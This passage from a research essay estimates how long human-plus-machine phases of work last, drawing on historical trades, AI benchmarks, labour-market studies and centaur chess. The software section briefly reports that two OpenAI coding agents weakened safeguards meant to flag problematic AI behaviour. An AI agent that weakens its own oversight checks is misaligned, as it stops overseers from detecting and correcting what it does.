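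Reference class forecasting still requires somebody to decide which past projects are similar, although Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) describe it as bypassing human judgement in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of how officials drew up one such budget, argues that bias in estimating is unavoidable and that trying to remove it outright is futile. Even so, reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration accurately in a test on 52 real projects.

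*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* points out that the main difficulty is finding enough similar projects with accurate records. Here only three phases have been completed, so a forecaster who wants a length that four out of five phases would not exceed has no better estimate than typesetting's 82 years.

The structured analogies method needs fewer cases. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested a version in which experts list every analogy they can think of, rate how similar each is to the new situation, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the new situation's possible outcomes. Someone else then derives the forecast from their answers. The experts predicted the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Those who didn't use the method were right 32% of the time, slightly better than chance, compared with 46% for those who did. Accuracy reached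 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

Choosing among a few decisions is easier to score than predicting a length of time. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts about two government schemes in an EU country, one subsidising students' laptops and the other teaching parents about internet safety. One of the five questions was how many weeks it would take half of the eligible students to join the laptop scheme, and the answer was 3.5 weeks.

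| Method | Experts | Average error on the weeks question | Average error on all five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 20 | 7.5 weeks | 95% |
| Analogies, working alone | 20 | 5.1 weeks | 87% |
| Delphi (anonymous forecasts, revised after feedback) | 10 | 3.9 weeks | 69% |
| Analogies, discussed in a group | 5 | 2.5 weeks | 43% |

Analogies helped only a little when experts worked alone, and made the forecasts worse on two of the five questions. These experts recalled about one analogy per scheme on average. A group of five did much better, but it was the only group, and all its members were highly experienced. Its error on the weeks question was still 71% of the true answer.

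The most relevant test for semi-automated phases used sales of new products. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) forecast American sales of 21 products, such as digital cameras and smartphones, from the sales histories of 23 older ones. They used the older products to set two numbers in their model, one for how quickly people buy a product on their own initiative and one for how strongly earlier buyers draw in others.

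| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
| The best older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

The difference between forecasting from the most similar product and from a random one could easily be due to chance, even though the researchers had compared products on 13 characteristics, including price, portability and purpose. Averaging several products helped more, but using more than five or six added little. A forecaster should therefore be wary of giving typesetting extra weight because it resembles AI's work with text.

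Having few cases looks like less of a handicap in that last result than in the survival estimate. But the electronics products came from one industry, and the researchers had first removed those with unusual sales patterns. They also assumed they knew each market's total size, so real forecasts would have been worse. Semi-automated phases vary far more than those products, and nobody has screened out the unusual ones.

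Forecasts based on the older products also consistently underestimated how fast newer ones would spread, because buyers influenced one another much more strongly in products launched after 1995. Averaging in more old products would not correct this error, since they all bias the forecast in the same direction.

### One chain counted as two cases

Typesetting and desktop publishing are not independent cases, because desktop publishers took over typesetters' work and both jobs passed to people who already wrote or designed the page. If they count as one phase, it ran from 1892 to about 1989, or 97 years. That leaves four cases, with a median length of also 97 years.

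By contrast, dividing typesetting into its three generations of equipment gives seven cases instead of five and lowers the median to 12 years. The events are the same in both calculations, so the 85-year difference comes entirely from how the forecaster divides them.

### Dates set with hindsight

People at the time would have dated some of these phases differently. In 1904 Barnett considered the Linotype's introduction complete by the end of 1903, because printers had adjusted and the future trend was reasonably clear. A forecaster who relied on that judgement would have recorded a transition of little more than a decade that ended with printers still in their jobs.

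The end of the bottle phase was no clearer. In 1905 the president of the glass blowers' union, Denis Hayes, was still convinced that the Owens machine could make only heavy bottles. He was right about the machines of that year, but later models could make almost every other kind.

Historians may also date recent phases differently in hindsight. Some leading architecture studios already make their own concept images, so a historian might later decide that specialist renderers were no longer needed by 2026. Counting rendering as a phase that ended after 31 years lowers the median of the five cases from 82 years to 31.

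### Wood engraving after photography

Wood engraving was another illustration trade whose specialists lost most of their work. Nineteenth-century magazines printed many of their pictures from boxwood blocks. An engraver cut away the parts that should stay white, and the block could then go on the press with the type. At first, an artist had to copy each picture onto the block by hand, and the engraver destroyed the copy while cutting.

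Photography took over the job of copying pictures onto the woodblock. Wagner (1995), in *The Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine*, dates American patents for this to 1857 and 1859, though printers did not use the methods widely until several years later. Engravers could now keep the original beside them while they worked, but they had to turn the tones of paintings and photographs into fine lines and dots. The United States had about 400 wood engravers in 1870, and their number was growing quickly. According to Commonplace's *Photography in Engraving on Wood*, photography "joined and transformed" the craft before replacing it.

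The halftone replaced wood engraving. It was a printing plate on which a photographic process had broken the picture into dots. In 1893 a magazine could buy one for less than $20, while a full-page wood engraving cost $300. By 1894 the magazine publisher Harper's had dismissed about half of its engravers. Cooper Union, a New York college that had trained hundreds of women engravers, had reacted even earlier. In 1890 it replaced its engraving classes with lessons in pen drawing for photographic reproduction.

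Photography had been part of wood engraving for about three decades when the new plates displaced the woodcut, though *The Future of Wood-Engraving*, an 1898 article, said the plates had "routed the woodcut in an instant". Counted from about 1865 to 1893, the semi-automated phase lasted 28 years. Adding it to the five original cases lowers the median from 82 years to 28.

The starting date is a guess, and the median depends on it. The phase and the median are both 34 years if we count from the patent of 1859, and both 16 if we count from 1877, when leading engravers began to imitate brushwork and photographic tones. It is also doubtful whether this period meets the definition of a semi-automated phase, because photography clearly saved the copyist's labour but not the engraver's.

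The years after the halftone fit the definition better. Early plates needed work by hand, so some engravers stayed on to burnish the areas that should print darkest and cut out the whites. Hiram Merrill, who had trained as a wood engraver, found this work dull, but in 1903 a British trade annual named him as one of the best halftone engravers in the United States. This second phase therefore lasted at least ten years. Adding it to the estimate at that minimum length leaves the median at 28 years.

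Wood engraving also allows a small comparison between countries. British magazines began using halftones in the late 1880s, and by the mid-1890s another photographic process, the line block, had largely replaced wood engraving for line drawings, according to COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes*. The two countries therefore made the change only a few years apart.

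Local conditions mattered more in typesetting, where union contracts may have delayed the change at New York's newspapers by up to 15 years. Subtracting those years lowers the median of the five original cases from 82 years to 67, a modest change compared with the effect of adding or dropping a trade. But nearly all the evidence is American, and trades elsewhere may have had very different histories.

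### Trades that kept their specialists

Historians of automation tend to study jobs that vanished, so their cases overstate how often a new tool ends an occupation. Product forecasters are prone to overstate how often products survive because, as Goodwin (2016) warns, only products that survived have long sales histories. Goodwin adds that people also choose analogies for being recent or easy to remember.

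Such a collection leaves out trades like graphic design and drafting, which began using labour-saving software in about the mid-1980s and still exist. If both phases began in 1985, they have lasted at least 41 years. Adding these two trades to the five original cases and wood engraving raises the median from 28 years back to 82.

These two trades are not a random sample either. Designers gained work partly by taking over desktop publishers' tasks, so the software that ended desktop publishing as a job also helped to sustain design. Including both the trade that gained and the trade that lost still gives a forecaster evidence about only one tool.

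A better reference class would start from a list of occupations drawn up before the outcome was known. The 338 occupations in Alpert and Auyer's review of official projections come close. Of these, 106 (31%) shrank between 1988 and 2000, whatever the cause. The list doesn't record which occupations received a labour-saving tool, or when, so it can't show how long a semi-automated phase lasts.

The low share of shrinking occupations is still a reason to estimate separately whether a specialist's job will end and how long that would take. For how long it would take, the past cases support a range from a few years to several decades, with no good reason to favour the middle.

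## How far has AI already moved through this phase in knowledge work?

By the end of 2026, some knowledge work was well into a semi-automated phase, but many other occupations showed little sign of entering one. Translators have been correcting machine output since about 2010. Programmers now hand many tasks to AI agents, programs that use a computer's tools to carry out jobs with many steps. On a test made of real freelance projects, the best agent delivered acceptable work 41% of the time in November 2026, up from 2.5% at the test's launch in 2025. Freelancers and young workers have lost some work, but far less than one might expect from these scores.

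### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the same tasks to models and to skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The tasks were new, harder than METR's earlier ones and mostly in software, and their answers could be checked. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

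The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated errors in the human completion times. But if those times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

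Even a specialist found the level hard to predict a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The measured 27 hours is much closer to the first guess. However, METR has since changed its tasks, partly because only 19 of the old ones would take a person more than eight hours.

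Agents do worse on the tasks that OpenAI researchers give them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish these tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
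|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents at OpenAI finish half of their tasks unaided only when the tasks are about two or three hours long, which is roughly a tenth of METR's longest horizon. The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at this rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

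Some of the gap may come from what OpenAI counts. An agent that does most of a task but needs one correction has not finished unaided, although it may have saved hours of work. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. The stricter count is still useful for dating a semi-automated phase, because it measures how often a person still has to step in.

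The kind of task matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Models are also weak where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. That is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt was good.

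### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to applying the removal rule, because it tests whether a client could do without the freelancer. It has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, at a cost of more than $140,000, which averages about 25 hours and $580 per project.

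An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the rates up to July 2026, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest one.

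| Date | Best automation rate | Projects that still needed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Before July 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| July 2026 (Fable 5) | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| November 2026 (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | 58.7% |

The best score has doubled about every three months. That pace can't last much longer, since one more doubling would bring it to 83%. The best score also comes from a single model, and the next two in the November comparison, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

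The 41% score comes from projects that are well defined and largely self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files, which in many jobs is a large part of the work. The score therefore does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. Brand and Burnham conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could automate a profession from end to end.

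On these projects, an agent is about as likely to succeed at work that took a professional several days as at work that took an hour, so METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI does not hold. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could write down quickly. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's time horizons to predict when AI will take over a given creative trade.

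### A steady rise or a sudden jump?

AI's progress looks gradual when researchers score many separate tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways automation might arrive. In a "crashing wave", AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, while in a "rising tide" it gradually gets better at nearly everything at once. The study uses over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks chosen from the US government's descriptions of occupations.

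The researchers found little evidence of crashing waves. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate fell by about a quarter in 15 months. The researchers had picked tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so the results don't cover work that involves things like visiting a building site.

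Most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index came within a few months of 2026, but even steady progress on each step of a project can produce a sudden rise in finished projects. If a project has ten steps, the agent is equally reliable at all of them, and a mistake in any of them makes the result unacceptable, then the agent's chance of finishing is the tenth power of its success rate per step.

| Success rate on each step | Finished projects |
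|---|---|
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first three rows are close to the index's scores at launch, in July and in November. In this example, the agent could already do more than two thirds of the steps while finishing almost no projects. A client would have noticed little change for a long time, then a very rapid improvement. The step rates are only illustrative, because real projects differ in length and agents can correct some of their own mistakes.

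### What people still check and correct

Agents now often deliver work that is mostly right, and a person has to find the part that isn't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models in a November 2026 test, including the two most capable, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

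AI output that scores 65% could save a great deal of labour or hardly any, depending on where it lost marks. An employee can quickly add a paragraph that is obviously missing, but may have to redo all the calculations to find an error buried in them.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the checking by building an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until its overall scores for four earlier models agreed with those of the human judges. On two newer models, the AI judge accepted far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

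One architectural project shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface materials. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the model in the design software, which agents still operate poorly.

AI can nevertheless do some of the correcting. In the same tests, results improved when a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. So the finishing work is shrinking, but people still decide whether the final product is acceptable.

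### What the work costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price can fall even as a model family improves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than the previous version. Customers care more about the price of a finished job, which depends on how many tokens an agent uses and how often it fails.

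The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of whether trying AI first saves money. Its testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project that would cost $580 on average from a professional. Suppose a client always lets the agent try first and hires the professional if it fails. At Fable 5's July success rate of 15.8%, the client pays up to $150 every time and another $580 in 84% of cases. The average project then costs up to $638, compared with $580 for hiring the professional at once. At Fable 5.2's November rate of 41.3%, the average falls to at most $490, if Fable 5.2 costs as much to run.

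Trying the agent first therefore saves money once it succeeds on more than about 26% of projects, or 34% if checking each result costs $50. The best score passed both levels between July and November 2026. But an agent that can do two fifths of the projects alone saves the client in this example only about 15%, or 7% with checking, so it may so far have had little effect on what clients pay. The savings could be larger if most attempts cost less than the limit, or if the professional charges less because they can start from the agent's failed attempt.

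The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 a year over 250 working days, though OpenAI's real cost is lower because it does not pay list prices for its own models. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff rather than lose their AI agents.

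Ordinary users get much of the benefit of generative AI without paying for it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, about 53% of the population used it within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. The report estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year more in value from it than they paid. Some of them may once have hired people to write or translate and now do that work themselves with AI, as designers came to do their own layout.

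### Translation

Translation has been in a semi-automated phase longer than any other knowledge trade. The software drafts the text, and a translator checks the draft against the original, corrects it and takes responsibility for the result. Translators call this post-editing. In 2010 Mirko Plitt and François Masselot timed twelve translators working on texts from the software company Autodesk. Post-editing increased their output by 74% on average, so each text took 43% less time.

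By the start rule, the phase had begun by 2010, at least for software manuals, because the labour per word had clearly fallen. It has therefore lasted at least 16 years. The drafts improved a great deal in that time, first with neural machine translation from about 2016 and then with chatbots.

Agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation from scratch. Translators earn less per hour only if the rate per word falls by a larger percentage than the time per word. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, or $50 an hour. With Autodesk's average gain from post-editing, the same translator would finish 870 words an hour, earning about $52 at 6 cents a word but less than $44 at 5 cents. A falling rate per word is therefore evidence of a semi-automated phase, but it doesn't by itself show that hourly pay is falling.

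Employment of interpreters and translators grew, though probably by less than it would have without machine translation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 58,000 in the United States in 2010 and roughly 75,000 in 2024. *Lost in Translation*, a 2025 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compared American regions and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where the use of Google Translate had grown more. It estimates that the country would have had about 28,000 more translators' jobs by 2023 without machine translation.

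That estimate depends on the regions being otherwise alike. The official count also includes interpreters, who translate speech in courts and hospitals and were less threatened by the software of the time. Translators who work only with text may therefore have fared worse than the group as a whole.

Translators themselves report heavier losses. In the Society of Authors survey of early 2024, 36% of translators said AI had cost them work, a larger share than among illustrators, and 43% said their income had fallen because of it. Like the illustrators' percentages, these can't be generalised, and literary translators were probably overrepresented in the sample.

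### Software

Programmers took up AI quickly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the accuracy of the output than trusted it. Clear evidence of a large saving took longer to appear.

In an early 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Programmers' own estimates are therefore weak evidence of a semi-automated phase, especially for tools they enjoy using.

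The tools have improved greatly since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so the newer model alone made people 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task and had no group working without AI, so it can't show the total time AI saves.

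A separate METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Companies that build AI are unusual employers, though, because their staff know the tools well and can use them almost without limit.

By the rule used for the past cases, programming at the leading AI companies is now in a semi-automated phase, because agents do a large part of the work and people still finish it. In October, OpenAI's researchers had to step in or do the work themselves on 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they gave to agents. They also have reason to check the tasks that agents finish alone, since OpenAI reported in the same month that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

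It is harder to tell whether customers pay less for software. Printers could count ems and translators can count words, but software has no such unit, and a company that can write programs more cheaply may write more of them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations (moves of a program from one system to another) that would not have been feasible without it. These migrations are extra output, much like the new type that newspapers set in place of plate matter after they bought Linotypes.

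### Freelancers

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early effects, because clients there can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it, such as writing and editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month than others, and their monthly earnings fell by 5%, with freelancers who had strong records affected too.

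Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job advertisements on another large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients were posting 21% fewer writing and coding jobs than one would expect from the trend in jobs that required more manual skill. Demand for this work evidently did not grow enough to make up for the labour saved, unlike demand for commissioned anime drawings in China. One reason may be that clients who need a short text can produce it themselves with the chatbot.

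The two figures measure different things. Fewer job advertisements mean less work for a platform's freelancers as a group, but Hui and colleagues followed people who were already working there. Newcomers may have suffered more of the loss.

### Young workers and everyone else

The strongest evidence of an effect on ordinary employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. The paper compared workers within the same firms, so a company shrinking for other reasons would not produce this result.

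Employment fell especially sharply among young software developers. By July 2025 it was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers held up. Pay changed much less than employment. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion using employment histories from about 285,000 American firms. After early 2023, firms that had begun to use generative AI employed fewer junior staff compared with firms that had not, while their number of senior staff kept growing. They reduced junior staff mostly by hiring fewer people, rather than by dismissing the juniors they had. The 1974 New York typesetting agreement likewise protected printers who already had jobs and closed the trade to newcomers.

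These results have other possible explanations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have affected young programmers first. Comparing workers within the same firm only partly solves this problem, because a firm that needs to save money may cut junior technical jobs first whether or not it uses AI.

A Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had taken up chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. Neither earnings nor hours changed noticeably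 in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%.

The users reported saving about 3% of their working time. That is much less than barcode scanners saved cashiers, and even the scanners were only a borderline case. With so little labour saved, large job losses would have been surprising.

The American and Danish findings can both be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, and their employment falls by 13% while nobody else's changes, total employment in the occupation falls by only about 1%, which a study of averages could miss. Humlum and Vestergaard also followed people who already had jobs, so they would not have seen most of the harm to people who were not hired.

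None of these studies covers 2026. The payroll data ended in July 2025, when agents could do hardly any of the projects in the Remote Labor Index without help. So the studies are better evidence about chatbots that answer questions than about agents that finish tasks, and they can't show how the large improvements of 2026 have affected employment.

### Which occupations are in the phase?

In only a few knowledge occupations has the price or the labour per unit clearly fallen while a person still finishes the work.

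| Occupation | Price or labour per unit | Who finishes the work | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | Labour per word well down by 2010; lower rates for post-editing | Translator | Grew, but probably more slowly than without the software |
| Software at leading AI companies | Labour per task falling quickly in 2026; price unclear | Programmer or researcher | Unclear |
| Other software work | Mixed evidence in 2025 | Programmer | Down among the young by 2025, stable or growing among older developers |
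| Freelance writing | Price unclear | Writer, or the client with a chatbot | Fewer jobs and lower earnings by 2023 |
| Freelance design, video and 3D work | An agent's attempt costs less than a professional, but often fails | Professional, on most projects | Unclear outside image markets |
| Accounting, teaching and office work in Denmark | About 3% of time saved by 2024 | The same worker as before | No measurable change |

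Freelance writing is the hardest to classify. The fall in jobs might mean that a semi-automated phase is under way, with specialists finishing a chatbot's drafts, or that the phase is already over for some texts because clients use the chatbot's version as it is. The phase may be over for short product descriptions but not for magazine articles.

In banking, law and consulting, AI's test results are far ahead of any change in the market. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scored 75.5% on tasks in these three fields that take a professional several hours. That score comes from the test's maker, and Brand and Burnham list an earlier version among the benchmarks whose tasks are too self-contained for a high score to indicate full automation. Legal professionals and financial advisers were also among the Danish workers whose pay and hours had not changed by 2024. A law firm that bills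 by the hour has little reason to pass on a saving until a competitor does, so legal work could become semi-automated some time before clients see lower fees, as happened with the Owens bottle machine.

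## Should the phase be expected to be shorter or longer with AI?

With AI, the phase will probably be shorter in work that clients can order, receive and judge on a screen, and longer where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. People today most often compare it to chess, where a person and a program working together (a "centaur") could beat programs alone for somewhere between 16 and 25 years.

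Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared software to chess on a New York Times podcast in February 2026. He put the centaur era in chess at 15 to 20 years. According to *Nothing to Check* (2026), an investor's essay, he said that software was already in its own centaur phase, which "may be very brief". Three months later, Marmorstein (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from chess in *Software's Centaur Era*, arguing that the centaur era of software had not really begun and that programmers would have work until it ended.

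The two partly disagree about when the phase starts. Marmorstein counts it from when a machine working alone beats the best people, as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In May 2026 he thought no coding agent had done that. *Cyborg periods*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts it from when people with AI do better than either could alone, which is closer to Amodei's usage and to the rule for dating the start in the older trades. An earlier start makes the phase longer but doesn't change when it ends.

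### When did chess programs stop needing help?

In June 1998 Kasparov played chess against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. According to Ozymandias (2019), a player who wrote a short history of such events, the real change came with eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. These offered $132,000 in prizes, and amateurs who were good at working with computers showed that a grandmaster with a fast machine would not necessarily win. Ozymandias found only three later events worth mentioning, in 2010, 2014 and 2017, and the games in 2010 were too fast for a team to finish properly.

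Even in the best years, the size of the centaurs' advantage depended on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often their moves matched those of Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers', mainly because of one series of computer matches in which the programs had more time than the freestyle teams.

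The 2014 tournament offers the most direct comparison, because each of its 30 players could either compete as a centaur or let a program play alone. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against programs, lost 13 and drawn 59. That is 55.7% of the points, or a lead of about 40 points on the chess rating scale. The 95% range for their score runs from roughly 50% to 62%, so luck could just about explain the lead. The centaurs also had White, and so the first move, in more than half of these games. With the colours balanced, they would have scored about 54%.

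More computing power could apparently replace the person's contribution. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, two participants ran a private chess program on unusually powerful machines, and centaurs broke even against it, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. A centaur team still won the tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

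By 2017 the centaurs had lost their lead over programs. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives the ratings that Ozymandias calculated for the players after 20 rounds of that year's event. A program called Zor had 2600, and the best three centaurs had between 2587 and 2589. Zor had won three games and drawn 17. If it had lost one of the games it drew, its rating would have been about 18 points lower, which is more than its lead. Ozymandias changed some results to allow for mouse slips and lost connections, so the ratings depend partly on one participant's judgement.

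The players were divided. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of the same event, Ozymandias thought a centaur was still better than a program, but by so little that it was "a moot point". Jef Kaan still expected to gain by choosing an attacking move when several programs' suggestions looked about equal. Thomas Zipproth pointed out that nearly every game was now a draw, so a slip of the mouse could matter more than anything a person added.

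Correspondence chess suggests a later date. Its players have days for each move and may use any program. Around 2018, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still described opening research as a collaboration between person and program, though ChessBase was selling a database for that research. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian champion in a 2017 event with a new move that a person had thought of and a computer had confirmed. Then neural-network programs arrived. Edwards won the world championship that began in 2020 with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win.

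| Evidence | Result | Years since 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle Battle, 2014 | Centaurs slightly ahead of most programs, level with one on powerful hardware | 16 |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | Best centaurs and best programs about equal | 19 |
| Correspondence chess, about 2020–23 | Almost every game drawn | 22–25 |

Amodei's figure of 15 to 20 years fits the two tournaments but not the correspondence games. Those games are weaker evidence because every player has a program and no program plays without a person. If two people help their programs equally well, the game may still be a draw, and no amount of help can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

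Centaur eras in other fields have varied widely in length. *Nothing to Check* puts the era in the board game Go at barely two years, from the program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 to the arrival of its more general successor, AlphaZero. By contrast, drivers have been supervising Tesla's Autopilot since October 2015. The essay argues that the era lasts longer where people can put their reasons into words and check the machine's work.

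The Go figure is doubtful because no major tournament paired people with programs, so nobody measured whether people could help. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a weakness that researchers had found with another program. Seven years after AlphaGo's victory, a person who knew about this weakness could presumably still have helped the program avoid it.

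The explanation also needs a correction for paid work. The ability to check the output keeps someone in the process, but specialists keep their jobs only if they can check it better than the customer can, as newspaper printers found.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Most experiments have found a much smaller benefit from teaming up with AI than freestyle chess would suggest. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two alone.

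| Who did better alone | Team's result compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| The AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |
| All experiments together | 0.23 standard deviations worse |

In one of the experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, but those who know less than it does overrule it when it is right.

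If this held everywhere, a person would stop being useful at about the time the AI became better than them. But chess teams kept their advantage for well over a decade after that. One likely reason is that freestyle players had practice: they learned the result of every game and got to know each program's weaknesses. In a typical experiment, by contrast, someone with no experience of the AI sees its advice and makes the final decision, often without finding out whether it was correct.

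A 2025 re-analysis of the same experiments by Julian Berger and colleagues supports this explanation. Teams did relatively better when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. With both this feedback and the AI's explanations, teams tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone, whereas explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. Berger and colleagues compared different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. Still, this is a reason to expect more from professionals who use the same tool every day than from the average study participant.

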